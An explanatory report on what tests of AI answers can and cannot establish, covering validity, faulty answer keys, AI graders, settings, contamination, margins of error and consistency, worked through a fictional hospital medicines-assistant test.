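# Limits of evaluation: what a test under declared conditions can and cannot establish about AI answers

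## What a test of AI answers records

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system chosen inputs under stated conditions and scores its outputs. When the system answers questions, the evaluation resembles a school exam. Someone writes the questions, the system answers them, a marker passes or fails each answer, and the marks add up to a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare products. Lawmakers use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks, meaning standard public tests, as indicators for classifying AI models by the risk they pose to society.

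*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the format of these tests to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which had funded much early AI research and seen many ambitious promises go unfulfilled. In 1966, for example, two leading researchers set a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. In the late 1980s, the agency began requiring researchers to work on concrete problems, with public data for building their systems and unseen data for scoring them.

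In this report, the fixture set is the fixed collection of questions and any accompanying material. The declared conditions are everything the testers state about how the test ran: the version of the system, its instructions and tools, the settings, the scoring rule and the date. The answer key holds the reference answers. The grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an answer passes. Production is the real use of the system, with its actual users, questions and surroundings. Usage varies between documents. For example, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean the set of tasks itself.

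The answer key is the easiest of these to overlook. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers put patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and compared the statements in the answers with a consultation centre's fact sheets. "Accuracy" therefore meant agreement with the fact sheets, and only on points the sheets covered. Gemini's accuracy averaged 97.6% and Copilot's 92.7%. Four answers got no accuracy score because nothing in them matched anything on the sheets, so they may have been right or wrong.

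### A constructed example: the medicines assistant

Suppose a hospital is thinking of giving its staff an assistant that answers questions about medicines and cites web pages in support. This example is fictional, including the test and its figures.

The hospital's pharmacists put together a fixture set of 300 questions. Of these, 240 are routine, each about a single fact, such as the usual adult dose of a common antibiotic. The other 60 are complex, such as a question about a patient with failing kidneys who already takes four other medicines, and a good answer has to combine several facts. The pharmacists also write the answer key, which a second AI model uses to mark each answer as a pass or a fail. The hospital records the web pages that the assistant cites, but the citations don't affect the mark.

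The assistant passes 238 of the routine questions and 53 of the complex ones. That makes 291 out of 300, or 97%.

### Five things in one score

The 97% result describes a specific combination of five things. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists them as the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period to which the result applies. Reynolds devised the list to check whether separate studies fit together, but it works just as well for describing a single study. For the medicines test, the fields might read as follows.

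| Field | Value in the medicines test |
|---|---|
| Object | The assistant as the hospital would install it: one version of the model, its web search and the hospital's standing instructions |
| Population | Questions in English about medicines the hospital stocks, written to the pharmacists' rules for routine and complex questions, in a ratio of four to one |
| Conditions | Each question typed once into a fresh conversation, with web search on and default settings; an AI grader working from the pharmacists' key |
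| Outcome | Whether the grader marked the answer as agreeing with the key |
| Period | The first week of October 2026, for the version then installed and the web as it then stood |

A product name is a poor guide to what was tested. In its ARIA programme, the American standards agency NIST (2025) tests what it calls an application, meaning a system built on generative AI rather than a model alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that even the same underlying model may have materially different capabilities when two companies serve it, for instance because one of them compresses it or limits how much text it can take in.

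The population is a rule for what counts as a case, and the 300 questions are only the cases that the pharmacists wrote under that rule. Reynolds objects that a phrase like "legal tasks" gives no way to decide whether the cases in a test and the cases at work are of the same kind. "Questions about medicines" has the same problem, because it leaves unclear whether herbal supplements or doses for children are included. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of Thai drug-information queries, all three chatbots did poorly on those two subjects, while general product information received the highest marks for correctness. With only four questions per category, this is only a hint, but it suggests that the choice of what to include could change a score considerably.

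The overall pass rate also depends on the mix of questions. The medicines assistant passed 99.2% of the routine questions and 88.3% of the complex ones. If the pharmacists had written equal numbers of each, the same assistant would have passed about 94% overall at these rates.

The Thai study also illustrates the outcome field, because its researchers scored correctness, completeness and risk separately. ChatGPT and Gemini gave no incomplete answers, even in the categories where they did poorly. A tester who recorded only completeness would have reported no failures for either.

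Test conditions can greatly change a model's score. In September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and determines how much of its earlier work the model keeps. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote, while the alternative preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the maximum reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the alternative. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

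Neither figure is the true one, and ARC Prize publishes both because they measure different things: how models compare through one plain interface, and how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI had seen a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of that model's poor results to a harness that, unlike the set-up in the company's own products, discarded the model's reasoning and cut off the older parts of long conversations.

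A swing that large would be surprising in the medicines test, because a single question about a dose does not depend on memory as a long game does. But the hospital also has settings it can switch on or off, most obviously web search. Even with identical settings, the answers may differ from run to run. The International Network notes that outputs still vary when testers set the model's deliberate randomness to zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. The pharmacists asked each question once, so a second run might well have come out at 289 or 293.

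The remaining condition is the period in which the test was run. Granat, Paź and Mirowska-Guzel (2025), in *Testing the knowledge of artificial intelligence chatbots in pharmacology*, put 60 multiple-choice questions about antifungal and lipid-lowering drugs to eight chatbots, and repeated the exercise a year later. They marked the answers against up-to-date pharmacology. Within a year, both the product behind a chatbot's name and the right answer to a question can change. The medicines assistant's answers can also change because it reads web pages that other people edit.

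With all five fields filled in, the result describes only past answers. One version of the assistant, with web search on, was tested on 300 specific questions in the first week of October 2026, and an AI grader marked 291 of its answers as agreeing with the pharmacists' key.

### Two accounts of validity

The hospital runs a test to draw a conclusion from the result. Whether the result justifies that conclusion is a question of validity, a term psychologists and educators have argued over since the early twentieth century. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, traces the present disagreement to whether each side thinks validity is a property of the test or of the conclusions people draw from its scores.

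*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) is the best-known modern defence of the view that validity is a property of the test. On this view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. A spelling test would be valid if spelling ability exists and good spellers score higher because they have more of it. Validity in this sense is a yes-or-no matter and doesn't depend on what anyone later does with the results.

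The rival account, which Hathcoat describes as dominant, treats validity as a property of the interpretation or use of a score. The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed its argument-based version. Under this version, anyone drawing a conclusion from a score has to state the inferences that lead to it and the assumptions behind each, then look for evidence for and against those assumptions. Support comes in degrees, and the same scores can support one conclusion well and another badly. Hathcoat gives the example of 20 exam questions on statistical hypothesis testing. If the scores are only meant to show what students achieved in one course, it may be enough to check the questions against the course's objectives. A more ambitious interpretation of the same scores would need much stronger evidence.

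Freiesleben and Zezulka carry this account over to AI and put it in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference that the two together support. In the medicines test, the measurement is 291 passes out of 300. If the inference I is that the assistant answered 291 questions correctly, the assumptions A must include that the answer key is right. Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to state the intended inference, state conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

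ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s, shows why it is worth judging each claim drawn from a test separately. When researchers built a new test set by imitating the original collection method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. This supported the claim that one model classifies images better than another, but not the claim that a model's error rate on ImageNet is its error rate on images in general. Both claims rested on the same scores, and a single verdict on "the validity of ImageNet" would probably have added nothing.

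Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That success is reasonable evidence that the system can also handle a linear algebra textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which on their view also involves common sense, adaptability and a grasp of one's own thinking. They add that a test that cannot support a grand claim may still support a modest one, and that discarding it would be a waste.

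The argument-based account is the more useful of the two for tests of AI answers. The people who rely on a score often did not build the test, and they want to know different things. The hospital's pharmacists may want to know which questions the assistant gets wrong, while a manager wants to know whether to buy it and a nurse whether to act on the answer on the screen. Calling the test valid would not answer any of these questions. The account of Borsboom and colleagues also requires an attribute for the test to measure, and it is far from clear what that would be for a product made of a language model, a search tool and a page of instructions. "Knowledge of medicines" may not be a single attribute of such a product, but the hospital can measure how often the answers agree with the key without deciding whether it is.

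This approach has a drawback. According to Reynolds, Freiesleben argued in 2026 that an account built on inferences gives too little help in saying what a word like "reasoning" means when it describes a model. Reynolds replies that claims about performance in practice can be made without settling that meaning. This seems right for the medicines assistant, since nothing the hospital needs to know depends on whether the product reasons. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as complementary, and it is still worth asking what caused a score, because the hospital would want to know if the assistant did well only because it had encountered the questions before.

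### What someone might conclude from the 97%

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces the approach to asking what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. At the hospital, people might draw at least five further claims from the 97%, each of which needs more evidence than that figure provides.

1. The score is right, in that the assistant really did give correct answers to 97% of the 300 questions. This needs evidence that the key is correct, that the grader applied it properly and that neither the settings nor leaked questions distorted the result.
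2. The assistant would do as well on similar questions. This needs an account of how the 300 questions relate to the larger stock of questions they stand for, with a margin of error.
3. It would do as well in production. This needs evidence that the staff's own questions and working conditions resemble those of the test, or else measurements from actual use.
4. The sources it cites are true. This needs a check of what the cited pages state against evidence independent of those pages.
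5. Acting on its answers is safe. This needs evidence about what happens to patients when staff act on the answers, including how much harm the wrong ones do and how often somebody catches them in time.

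## Errors inside the test: answer keys, graders, settings and leaked questions

The narrowest claim on the hospital's list is that the assistant correctly answered 97% of the pharmacists' 300 questions. Even this could be false if there were errors in the answer key, the grading or the test settings. If the assistant had been exposed to the questions before the test, the figure could be accurate but misleading.

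### Wrong answer keys

Some of the best-known hard benchmarks contain many bad questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check the questions and reference answers with help from AI models. They accepted only 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the repairs fixed ambiguous wording or missing information rather than a wrong answer. Eight leading models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version than on the old one. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points.

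FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, had similar trouble. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reported in a May 2026 notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It then had people check the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

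These are extreme cases. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, reports an audit of the Arabic benchmarks used in its evaluation that removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions. The share removed ranged from 0.6% on a test of cultural knowledge to 18.2% on MedAraBench, a medical test. For about half of the removed questions, at least two of the AI judges marked the reference answer as wrong.

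Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, inspected suspicious items from seven benchmarks and found that many errors came from mechanical labelling rules rather than slips by a question writer. One reference answer on Japanese business etiquette stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, apparently because an automatic judge had preferred the wordier text. Other errors were inherited from older benchmarks, which developers often reuse because building one from scratch is expensive.

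Some medical test questions also have no answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. Some reference answers relied on misread patient notes or faulty arithmetic, and some questions were impossible to answer. The auditors suggest keeping the impossible questions and changing the correct answer to "not available", so that a model gets credit for declining. The pharmacists' 60 complex questions could easily have this problem. If a dose depends on the patient's weight and the question doesn't give it, the best reply is to ask for it, but that reply would be marked wrong if the answer key gave a number.

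Checking every key by hand is slow, so auditors usually start with the questions on which models disagree with the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) did this for cybersecurity benchmarks, flagging a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. An automated verifier then checked flagged questions and found the key right in most of them (65.4%) and wrong in 23.8%. The 23.8% is not the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole, because the audit picked out the questions most likely to be faulty.

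Land and Bikel do better by asking which models disagree. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In their version, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. The floor c reflects lucky guesses. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key. For a hard question with a correct key, d should be near 1, since models match the key more often as they improve. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, with d set to 1 and then to 0, and flag it if the second fit is better.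 Across 114 models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys, though the verdict on each came from an AI model weighing the opinions of other AI models.

None of this catches a wrong key that all the models agree with, as *Jais 3* acknowledges. Such errors are probably more worrying for the hospital. If the key gives an outdated dose and the web pages that the assistant reads repeat it, the assistant's wrong answer passes. If the pharmacists recheck only the nine failures, their corrections can only raise the score, so they also need to recheck a sample of the 291 passes.

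### Graders that accept wrong answers

In programming tests, the answer key and the grader are more or less the same set of automatic checks, which the model's code has to pass. OpenAI had software engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the reviewed tasks. In one task, the checks required a function named "get_annotation", which the instructions did not mention, so many correct solutions failed. OpenAI had chosen tasks that its o3 model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it does imply that at least 16% of the 500 tasks were faulty.

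OpenAI then recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the faults make the grading too lenient rather than too strict, with checks so thin that an incomplete fix passes.

For answers written in prose, the grader is often another AI model. Two numbers describe how well such a grader works. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The observed pass rate mixes correct answers that the grader accepted with wrong ones that it let through:

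observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader in the medicines test accepts every correct answer but also accepts 40% of wrong ones. Its sensitivity is then 1 and its specificity 0.6, so the true pass rate is (0.97 + 0.6 − 1) / (1 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.57 / 0.6 = 0.95. The assistant got 285 answers right and 15 wrong, and the grader accepted six of the wrong ones. Correcting for this lowers the pass rate by only two percentage points, from 97% to 95%, but raises the number of mistakes from the nine the hospital counted to 15. The pass rate falls most on the complex questions,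 from 88% to about 81%, if the grader is equally lenient on them.

Graders can also make a system look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (a specificity of 0.7). It overstates a system's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. An assistant that was right 95% of the time would score only 87%, because the grader would wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly accepted.

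Measured error rates vary widely. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI model classified pairs of comments from scientific reviews as similar or not. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). An AI judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) did much worse. It monitored agents that handled real transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the patterns of failure. In one batch it reported no failures.

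The formula cannot correct a result like that. If the medicines grader had passed all 300 answers, then with a sensitivity of 1 the formula would give 100% whatever the specificity. A perfect score can come from a perfect assistant or from a grader that never fails anything, and only answers that people have checked can show which. The formula is also unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. Such a grader passes right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so the denominator is close to zero and, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result.

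To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the hospital needs a calibration set of answers marked by both people and the AI grader. This is difficult with a good assistant because it gives so few wrong answers. Suppose the pharmacists mark a separate batch by hand and find 15 wrong answers, and the grader had caught nine of them. The estimated specificity is again 0.6, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. The corrected pass rate could then be from about 92% to 96%, before counting any other uncertainty.

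The pharmacists could add wrong answers from weaker chatbots. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set and the test have different shares of correct answers, provided that the grader's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers are the same in both. A weaker chatbot's mistakes may be easier to spot, which would break this assumption. The researchers who classified review comments had no pairs in their calibration set in which both comments came from human reviewers. They assumed that the error rates carry over to such pairs, which they call plausible but untested.

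With only 300 answers, the pharmacists should probably mark them all themselves. Lee and colleagues compared seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from people's votes between pairs of answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human judgements alone. The correction is more useful when there are many thousands of answers or when the AI grader is very good. But it removes only the grader's errors, so if the people who mark the calibration set rely on a faulty key, the corrected score will have the same faults.

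### Settings that change the score

A tester can use different settings without making an error, as the two ARC Prize scores showed. An error occurs when a tester reports a score without the settings, or when the test runs with settings other than the ones the tester chose.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measures several of these effects, mostly on models released in 2025. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompt wordings and temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Average scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

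Changing the agent software, which gives a model its tools, had a clearer effect. On SWE-bench Verified, it moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15.

The largest source of variation was the API provider, the company whose computers run the model and send back its answers. Anyone can host an open model, and its score can vary widely between hosts, although in principle they all offer the same thing. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reads Epoch AI's chart as showing that the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others.

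Much of that gap probably has nothing to do with how well the model reasons. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and others refused requests that came too quickly. In this experiment Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published scores. One provider, Amazon Bedrock, also did not receive the instruction setting how much gpt-oss should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same. A tester using Bedrock who reported "high reasoning effort" would have been wrong without knowing it.

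These errors take little effort to look for. A tester can search the logs for empty and truncated answers, run a few questions through the developer's own service for comparison, and check that changing a setting has an effect. The hospital's most important setting is web search, and the pharmacists can check the logs to confirm that the assistant searched.

### Questions the system has seen before

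Contamination means that a system had access to the test questions or their answers, either in its training data or on the web during the test. A remembered or copied answer can still be correct, so contamination does not make the count of correct answers wrong. However, the count no longer reflects how well the system answers questions it hasn't seen.

There is direct evidence that SWE-bench Verified tasks leaked into models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number.

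Faulty keys can also reveal contamination. Land and Bikel found one reward model, a model trained to score the answers of other models, that agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. A model is unlikely to match so many wrong keys independently of the benchmark. They think the model had either been exposed to the benchmark data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark, but they cannot tell which.

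Most outside testers cannot see a model's training data, so they must infer contamination from its answers. One method is to reword the questions, which should lower the score of a model that memorised the originals but have little effect on one that understands the subject. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, calibrated this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the reworded version, after subtracting the same gap for a clean model, one not trained on the questions. The subtraction was needed because on one benchmark the rewording made the questions harder for every model, and even clean models showed a raw gap of about 21 points. The method failed completely for models trained on the reworded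 questions, but comparing their scores on those questions with their scores on newly written ones exposed the contamination.

Xiao and Cheng then examined 47 public models, most of them several years old. The models ranked in almost the same order on the reworded questions as on the originals, with a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that contamination raises scores but rarely changes which model ranks first. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two assistants, but much less so for the hospital, which wants to know how often one assistant is wrong.

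An assistant with web search can also find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with medical exam questions, which people copy onto revision sites and forums. The main system they tested could find answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. Once it had found a leaked answer, its accuracy was above 95% on most of the benchmarks they used. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another benchmark, MedQA.

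The effect on overall scores was smaller than one would expect from these figures, at most about 4%. One likely reason is that the systems would have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. With web search off, the main system scored 89% on MedQA.

To detect such leaks, Wang and colleagues searched the record of visited pages for known question banks and for long stretches of text matching the question, and had an AI model judge whether a page gave the answer away. On one benchmark that people had also checked by hand, this method found 83% of the leaks and raised no false alarms. The hospital would have to save every page the assistant opened, because the assistant may read pages it doesn't cite. The hospital would also have to decide what counts as a leak, since the assistant is meant to find information such as a dose on the manufacturer's website, but not the pharmacists'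 question with the answer underneath.

### Hidden test sets

The obvious defence against leaked questions is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme to do this as a neutral third party. Organisations give NIST unpublished data and a task, and developers submit their models. NIST then runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually.

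The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST describes the first tasks as image analysis, so for now they don't help someone buying an assistant that answers questions in text. In its *FAQs*, NIST also cautions against expecting a model to get similar results on new data and tasks.

Keeping test questions private addresses leaks but does not fix other errors. Most of FrontierMath was private, but 42% of its problems needed correction or removal. Privacy may even make errors in the answer key harder to find, because outsiders cannot check questions they cannot see. Critics of Humanity's Last Exam could point out its errors because the questions were public.

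The public also has to trust whoever holds the questions. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Unless the tester runs the model on its own machines, each test also sends the questions to another company. Epoch AI notes that some evaluators avoid developers' own services for private benchmarks because data protection is often weaker there.

A sealed test is less suitable for a product that searches the web. Cutting off the web would stop the medicines assistant from finding leaked answers, but it would also disable the search tool the hospital is paying for. The pharmacists are better off writing their own questions, keeping them unpublished and leaving the search on.

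Suppose they have done that, rechecked the key, marked every answer by hand and confirmed from the logs that the settings took effect. Instead of reporting that an AI grader passed 291 answers, they could accurately report that this version of the assistant, with web search on and default settings, answered 285 of these 300 questions correctly in the first week of October 2026.

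## From the tested questions to others of the same kind

The hospital mainly wants to use the results on those 300 questions to predict how the assistant would do on other questions about the medicines it stocks, written to the pharmacists' rules. This is a smaller step than predicting how it would do in real use, where nurses may ask things no pharmacist would have thought of. It still depends on assumptions about how the 300 questions came to be in the test.

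### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions similar to those in the test. The best estimate of both may be the same, for example 97%, but the margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

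A formula makes the difference clearer. Suppose the assistant has a probability p of answering a given question correctly on any one attempt, and p varies from question to question. If testers draw n questions at random and ask each one K times, the average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, has a variance of

Var(p) / n + E[p(1 − p)] / (nK)

where Var(p) is the variation between questions and E[p(1 − p)] is the average inconsistency on a single question. Benchmark accuracy concerns only the questions in the test, so for that purpose the Var(p) term drops out. An assistant that marked up the same passes and failures every time would have no inconsistency at all. One run would settle its benchmark accuracy exactly, and a hundred further runs would add nothing to what the hospital knew about its generalized accuracy. Only new questions would help.

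Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). In its summary of the GPQA-Diamond results, NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, a buyer could say that one model did better on the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond, but not that it would do better on others like them.

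To separate the variation between questions from the inconsistency on each one, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple version is a stripped-down form of the item response formula that Land and Bikel used to find wrong keys:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

with θ again the system's ability and b the question's difficulty. The model treats the values of b as draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates how widely they spread. For a single system, this requires asking each question several times. If the assistant gets one question right five times out of five and another wrong five times out of five, the questions differ. If it gets each of them right three times out of five, the assistant is inconsistent. The pharmacists asked every question once, so they cannot tell which explanation fits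 their nine failures.

Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show that the same average can come from different patterns of results across questions. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the table problems were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions than their results on the logic task.

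Mixed models usually give narrower margins of error than simple averages, but they require extra assumptions that testers can only partly check. They also estimate how hard each question is for the AI models. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. The pharmacists' labels seem to match difficulty for the AI better, since the assistant did much worse on the questions they called complex.

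### A margin of error for the medicines test

Suppose for the moment that hand marking had confirmed all 291 passes. A standard way to put a margin of error around a proportion is the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of passes, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 291 passes out of 300, the interval runs from about 94.4% to 98.4%. With the 285 correct answers that the pharmacists found by hand, it would run from 91.9% to 96.9%. The 95% means that if the pharmacists repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true generalized accuracy.

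The formula in most textbooks is simpler, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and gives 95.1% to 98.9%. But it works badly for small tests and for scores near 100%. If the assistant had passed all 300 questions, the formula would give a margin of zero, even though some uncertainty would remain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions per test, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

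Bowyer and colleagues also warn against relying on a test's total size when the test is made up of smaller parts. The assistant passed 53 of the 60 complex questions, and the Wilson interval for those questions alone runs from about 78% to 94%. A hospital that mostly cares about complex questions has learned much less than the overall interval suggests.

All these intervals assume that the questions are drawn randomly and independently from the target population. In Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), that population is explicitly hypothetical, an infinite and unseen stock of questions. The pharmacists didn't draw their questions at random but wrote the ones that occurred to them, probably favouring common medicines and questions whose answers they could easily check. They could do better on the routine questions by drawing medicines at random from the stock list and then drawing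 a type of question for each. Nobody has a list of all possible complex questions, so for those the random draw remains hypothetical, and the interval leaves out any error from how the pharmacists chose them.

Independence is also doubtful. Say the test contains five questions about each of 60 medicines. The assistant may well answer all five from the same web page, so one bad page can cause several failures. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation ρ. It is 0 if questions about the same medicine are no more likely to fail together than any others, and 1 if all five always pass or fail together. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, gives the survey statistician Kish's formula for the resulting loss of information, which he called the design effect:

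design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of questions in each cluster. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would have been equally informative.

If the nine failures concerned nine different medicines, there would be no sign of clustering and the original interval could be kept. If all nine concerned just two medicines, ρ would be about 0.9 and the design effect about 4.5. The 300 questions would then provide about as much information as 66 independent ones, and the interval would run from roughly 90% to 99%. The score is 97% in both cases, so a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which interval applies.

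Clustering can matter more than this in real benchmarks. Miller found that standard errors, which determine the width of the interval, were more than three times as large after allowing for clustering. A threefold increase has the same effect as losing eight-ninths of the questions. The correction works well only with many clusters, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, so the 60 medicines would be just enough. But if the assistant took nearly all its answers from three drug-information sites, the relevant clusters might be the sites, which would be far too few for the correction to work well.

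### Asking the same question again

Inconsistency affects planning as well as the margin of error. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that people can plan around failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not around unpredictable ones. A steady assistant that always fails the same nine questions and an erratic one with a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt would both average 97%. The pharmacists could tell staff to look up the steady assistant's nine topics elsewhere, but no such list would help with the erratic one. If 60 nurses asked the erratic assistant the same question, the chance that all 60 got a correct answer would be 0.97 to the power of 60, or about 16%.

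The most detailed measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. One benchmark, GAIA, had 165 tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulated customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. They ran every task five times and turned off deliberate randomness in the output where the model had that setting.

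Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. A model that fails everything is therefore perfectly consistent, so the figure means little without the accuracy beside it.

Consistency was low for all 15 models. Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, which also covers things like coping with reworded instructions, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

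It isn't clear how far this applies to the medicines assistant. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks with one agent set-up for each, and 26 tasks is very few. An agent that handles a refund also has many more chances to go wrong than an assistant that looks up a dose. The complex questions are a bigger worry, because the assistant may combine the same facts differently each time. The pharmacists could check this by asking each of the 60 complex questions five times, which would take only 240 more answers.

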